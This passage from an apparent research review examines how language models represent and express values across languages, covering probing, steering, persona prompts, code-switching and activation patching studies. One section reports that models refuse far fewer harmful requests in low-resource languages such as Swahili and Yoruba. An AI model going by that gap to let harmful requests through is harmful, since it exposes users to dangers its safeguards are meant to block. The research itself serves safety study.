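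Values may differ from facts in this respect. Canada has one capital, so "Toronto" is a mistake wherever it appears. But if the middle layers favour independence and the Hindi answer favours family duty, no similar fact makes the earlier state the model's real opinion and the later one an error. Texts in different languages also agree more about Canada's capital than about what children owe their parents. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), models recall facts better when they appear often in the training text, and get some rare facts right through transfer from other languages. A model's Hindi answers about family duty could draw mostly on what it learned from Hindi text, and there might be no shared version for it to translate.

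### Probing and steering values

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this question. It covered seven types of human value, 16 languages and three series of models, and found that the models represented value concepts in many languages. But the representations were inconsistent between languages, and transfer between languages with a lot of training text and those with little went in only one direction. The researchers could also use a model's dominant language to control its alignment with values in other languages.

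*Same Values, Different Languages?*, the September 2026 study of Chinese social values, used its dilemmas to examine the internal states of four open-weight models. For each value, such as the rule of law, the researchers averaged these states separately for actions that fit the value and actions that conflict with it, then took the difference between the two averages as the direction for that value. On new dilemmas, these directions distinguished the two kinds of action with an average accuracy of 84%, ranging from 75% to 92% across the 12 values.

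This shows that the models distinguish the actions, but not which action they prefer. Someone who breaks the law for profit can still tell lawful from unlawful conduct. In one of the study's dilemmas, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to push ahead, for the sake of local freedom, with resorts that may damage wildlife habitats. Asked to rate from 0 to 4 how much pushing ahead resembled its own choice, Mistral-7B answered 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. A probe could recognise the pro-freedom option perfectly in all four languages without predicting any of those answers.

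Steering tests whether a direction can affect choices. The researchers added each value's direction in the half of the layers that separated the actions best. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B chose the action that fitted the value, averaged over all 12 values.

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.6% | 68.2% |
| English | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| Japanese | 61.7% | 71.0% |
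| Russian | 62.2% | 70.1% |

Directions learned from the Chinese dilemmas also raised the models' ratings of these actions in all five other languages tested. The study's interpretation, that languages partly share value-related representations, seems right. However, the size of a shared direction's effect can vary by language. At the same steering strength, choices that favoured the rule of law rose by 8 percentage points in English and 29 in Japanese.

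It is also unclear what the directions contain. The action that fitted the value was Option A, so steering the model towards whichever option came first would produce the same gain. Swapping the options could rule this out. A direction can also reflect several things at once. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) warns that a direction for morality may partly capture emotion, because moral statements tend to be emotionally charged.

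A direction can also steer a model successfully without representing a value. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) steered models towards figurative language in six languages, more effectively than by adding random directions of matched size. Figurative language is a matter of style, so an evaluator who assumes that anything they can steer is a value could mistake an expressive shift for a value shift.

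### When a model recognises something but doesn't act on it

Identical representations can still lead to different trade-offs. Suppose the middle layers represent how much a dilemma involves family duty (6) and independence (5), with the same numbers in English and Hindi. Later layers then weigh them:

verdict = family weight × 6 − independence weight × 5

A positive verdict favours the family. If the weights are 1 and 1.5 in English, the verdict is −1.5, and if they are 1.5 and 1 in Hindi, it is 4. The model would have different priorities in each language, which is a value shift. But a probe of the middle layers would find no difference between the languages, because they share a representation there, so the shift would look expressive.

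In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Yoruba. A direction in the models' activations, learned from the first group of languages, still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, often even where the models seldom refused. But the signal was weaker in the second group, and strengthening it restored many of the refusals.

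The models therefore had information about harm that they often failed to act on. Preventing harm may count for less in those languages, or the models may have understood the requests less well, which would weaken the harm signal without changing their priorities.

Something else in the prompt can also override a model's knowledge. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked three models about customs in 75 countries, such as whether a host in Indonesia should open a gift straight away. When the prompt named the country, 58 to 75% of the models' answers matched the documented custom. When it also stated a false custom, only 16 to 43% did. The researchers then stopped two of the models from using the false statement while answering. The share of matching answers rose from 18% to 58% for Llama and from 14% to 67% for Gemma, almost as high as when the statement wasn't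 in the prompt. The models still had the right information, but the false statement had overridden it.

### Late layers can decide the verdict

Treating late differences as expressive assumes that a model has made its judgment before the last layers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which moral concepts could be read particularly well from models' states in the middle layers. But recognising that a dilemma involves loyalty is different from deciding what to do about it.

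*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) traced how models come to judge something good or bad. In Llama and Qwen models, the judgment reached half its final strength 60 to 90% of the way through the layers, and in Gemma models it reached that point even later. In a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B, 60 to 90% would be roughly layers 19 to 29. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B began putting facts into the target language at about layer 28. The two processes could therefore overlap, so a difference that appears at layer 28 could be in the wording, the verdict or both.

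### A changed representation can be an adopted viewpoint

Inferring a value shift from a changed representation is also problematic, because telling a model to play a role can change the representation too. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B using uncontroversial actions, such as lying to a supervisor to avoid a work shift, with no role in the prompt. They then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes to controversial actions that conservatives usually approve of. The probes gave these actions a median probability of being acceptable of 3 to 21% in the liberal role, depending on the probe, and 67 to 97% in the conservative role.

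A single sentence in the prompt changed how the model represented right and wrong, although its weights stayed the same. A question in Arabic might have a similar effect if the model shifts toward the outlook it associates with Arabic speakers. Evaluators should therefore describe the same user and place in both languages' prompts before comparing representations, as they should when comparing answers.

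If a language reliably brings out a different character with stable priorities, the difference counts as a value shift. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) looked for such a character in Qwen3-32B. For each of 31 languages, they found the direction in the model's activations that separates its ordinary assistant behaviour from its role-playing. They compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

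| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| English, measured twice | 0.969 |
| English and Spanish | 0.911 |
| Swahili, measured twice | 0.886 |
| English and Chinese | 0.621 |
| English and Swahili | 0.378 |

Random variation can't easily explain the low figure for Swahili, because two measurements in Swahili agreed well. In general, the less text a language had on the web, the less its direction resembled the English one. Chinese was an exception, because it had plenty of text but its direction was unusual. The researchers suggest that Qwen's Chinese developer may have trained the assistant differently in Chinese.

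However, the directions capture how the assistant differs from other characters, not how it would weigh family against independence. The model also played its roles fully in 82% of replies in languages with plenty of text but only 38% in those with little, so weaker ability may have affected the comparison. Although the directions differed greatly between languages, steering with a language's own direction changed safety behaviour only slightly more than steering with the English one. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, likewise found that the similarity between two languages' refusal directions imperfectly predicts whether one works in the other.

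### What happens when a prompt mixes languages

Many users mix languages within a sentence. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, compared two kinds of mixed question. One used English grammar with some words from another language, as in "Who wrote" followed by the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*. The other used Korean grammar with the title in English. For each mixed question, they measured whether the model's states were closer to those for the all-English version or the other version:

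anchor bias = similarity to English version − similarity to other version

Across ten models and nine languages paired with English, the average bias was +0.25 with English grammar and −0.32 with the other language's grammar. The difference remained when both kinds of question contained similar proportions of English, though the language of the words also mattered. The difference was clearest in the upper layers, and the bias towards the other language was strongest in the last 30% of them. The models also answered worse when the grammar wasn't English, and steering those late layers towards English improved their answers.

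The questions were factual, so the results don't show that a model's values follow the grammar. But they suggest that a prompt in two languages won't necessarily put the model halfway between them. An evaluator who puts English instructions around a Hindi dilemma may get results close to those for either an all-Hindi prompt or an all-English one.

The same method could help with translation problems. An evaluator could write a dilemma about family duty once with English grammar and once with Hindi grammar, keeping the word "duty" in English both times. If the advice still changed, a poor translation of that word couldn't be the cause.

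### Moving a state between languages

Activation patching can test whether a difference inside the model changes its answer. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used it on four-option reading questions that Gemma 3 4B got right in one language and wrong in another. They copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one.

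| State copied into the failing run | Accuracy after copying at layer 17 |
|---|---|
| From the same question | 71% |
| From a different question | 26% |
| Average over all questions | 24% |

Copying the state from the same question just one layer earlier gave only 22%. The other two rows are controls, and they show that the improvement depended on information about the particular question. When the researchers copied states between translation runs, however, the controls showed that at layers 15 and 16 a state from any successful run into English could switch the output to English, whatever its content. Without the controls, the researchers could have mistaken this general push towards English for a transfer of meaning.

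Qian and Scherrer also found a late signal that clearly distinguished related languages, but changing the model's state at the end of the prompt did not change which of those languages it used. Someone who detected the signal with a probe could have wrongly concluded that the signal controlled the choice of language at that point.

A similar test could examine value judgments. Suppose a model recommends lending a fifth of the user's savings to a brother when asked in Hindi but advises against it in English. The evaluator could ask for the verdict as a single letter, so that the output language doesn't matter, and copy the model's internal state from the English run into the Hindi run at each layer in turn. Copying at the last layers would change the letter almost automatically because the state there already contains the answer, so the informative result is the earliest layer at which copying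 changes the letter.

Even an early change might mean only that the model misread this dilemma in one language. A value shift should affect many dilemmas in the same direction. The evaluator could average the difference between the model's internal states in English and Hindi over many loan dilemmas, then add that average to its internal states during Hindi runs on new topics.

| What the average difference changes | What it would suggest |
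|---|---|
| Nothing outside the loan dilemmas | Something specific to those questions |
| Verdicts on all kinds of question | A general habit, such as saying no more often |
| Verdicts on care for parents and other family dilemmas, but not on unrelated ones | A different weight on family duty |

The last result would be good evidence of a value shift if the prompts fixed the user's city and the model understood the dilemmas equally well in both languages. The evidence would be stronger still if adding the reverse difference to English runs moved the advice towards the family.

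The test would work less well on models that reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues found that the language of that reasoning can change the verdict, so the difference may build up over hundreds of words instead of being present at the end of the prompt. Outside evaluators also can't run the test on Claude or the main GPT models, because the companies keep the weights private.
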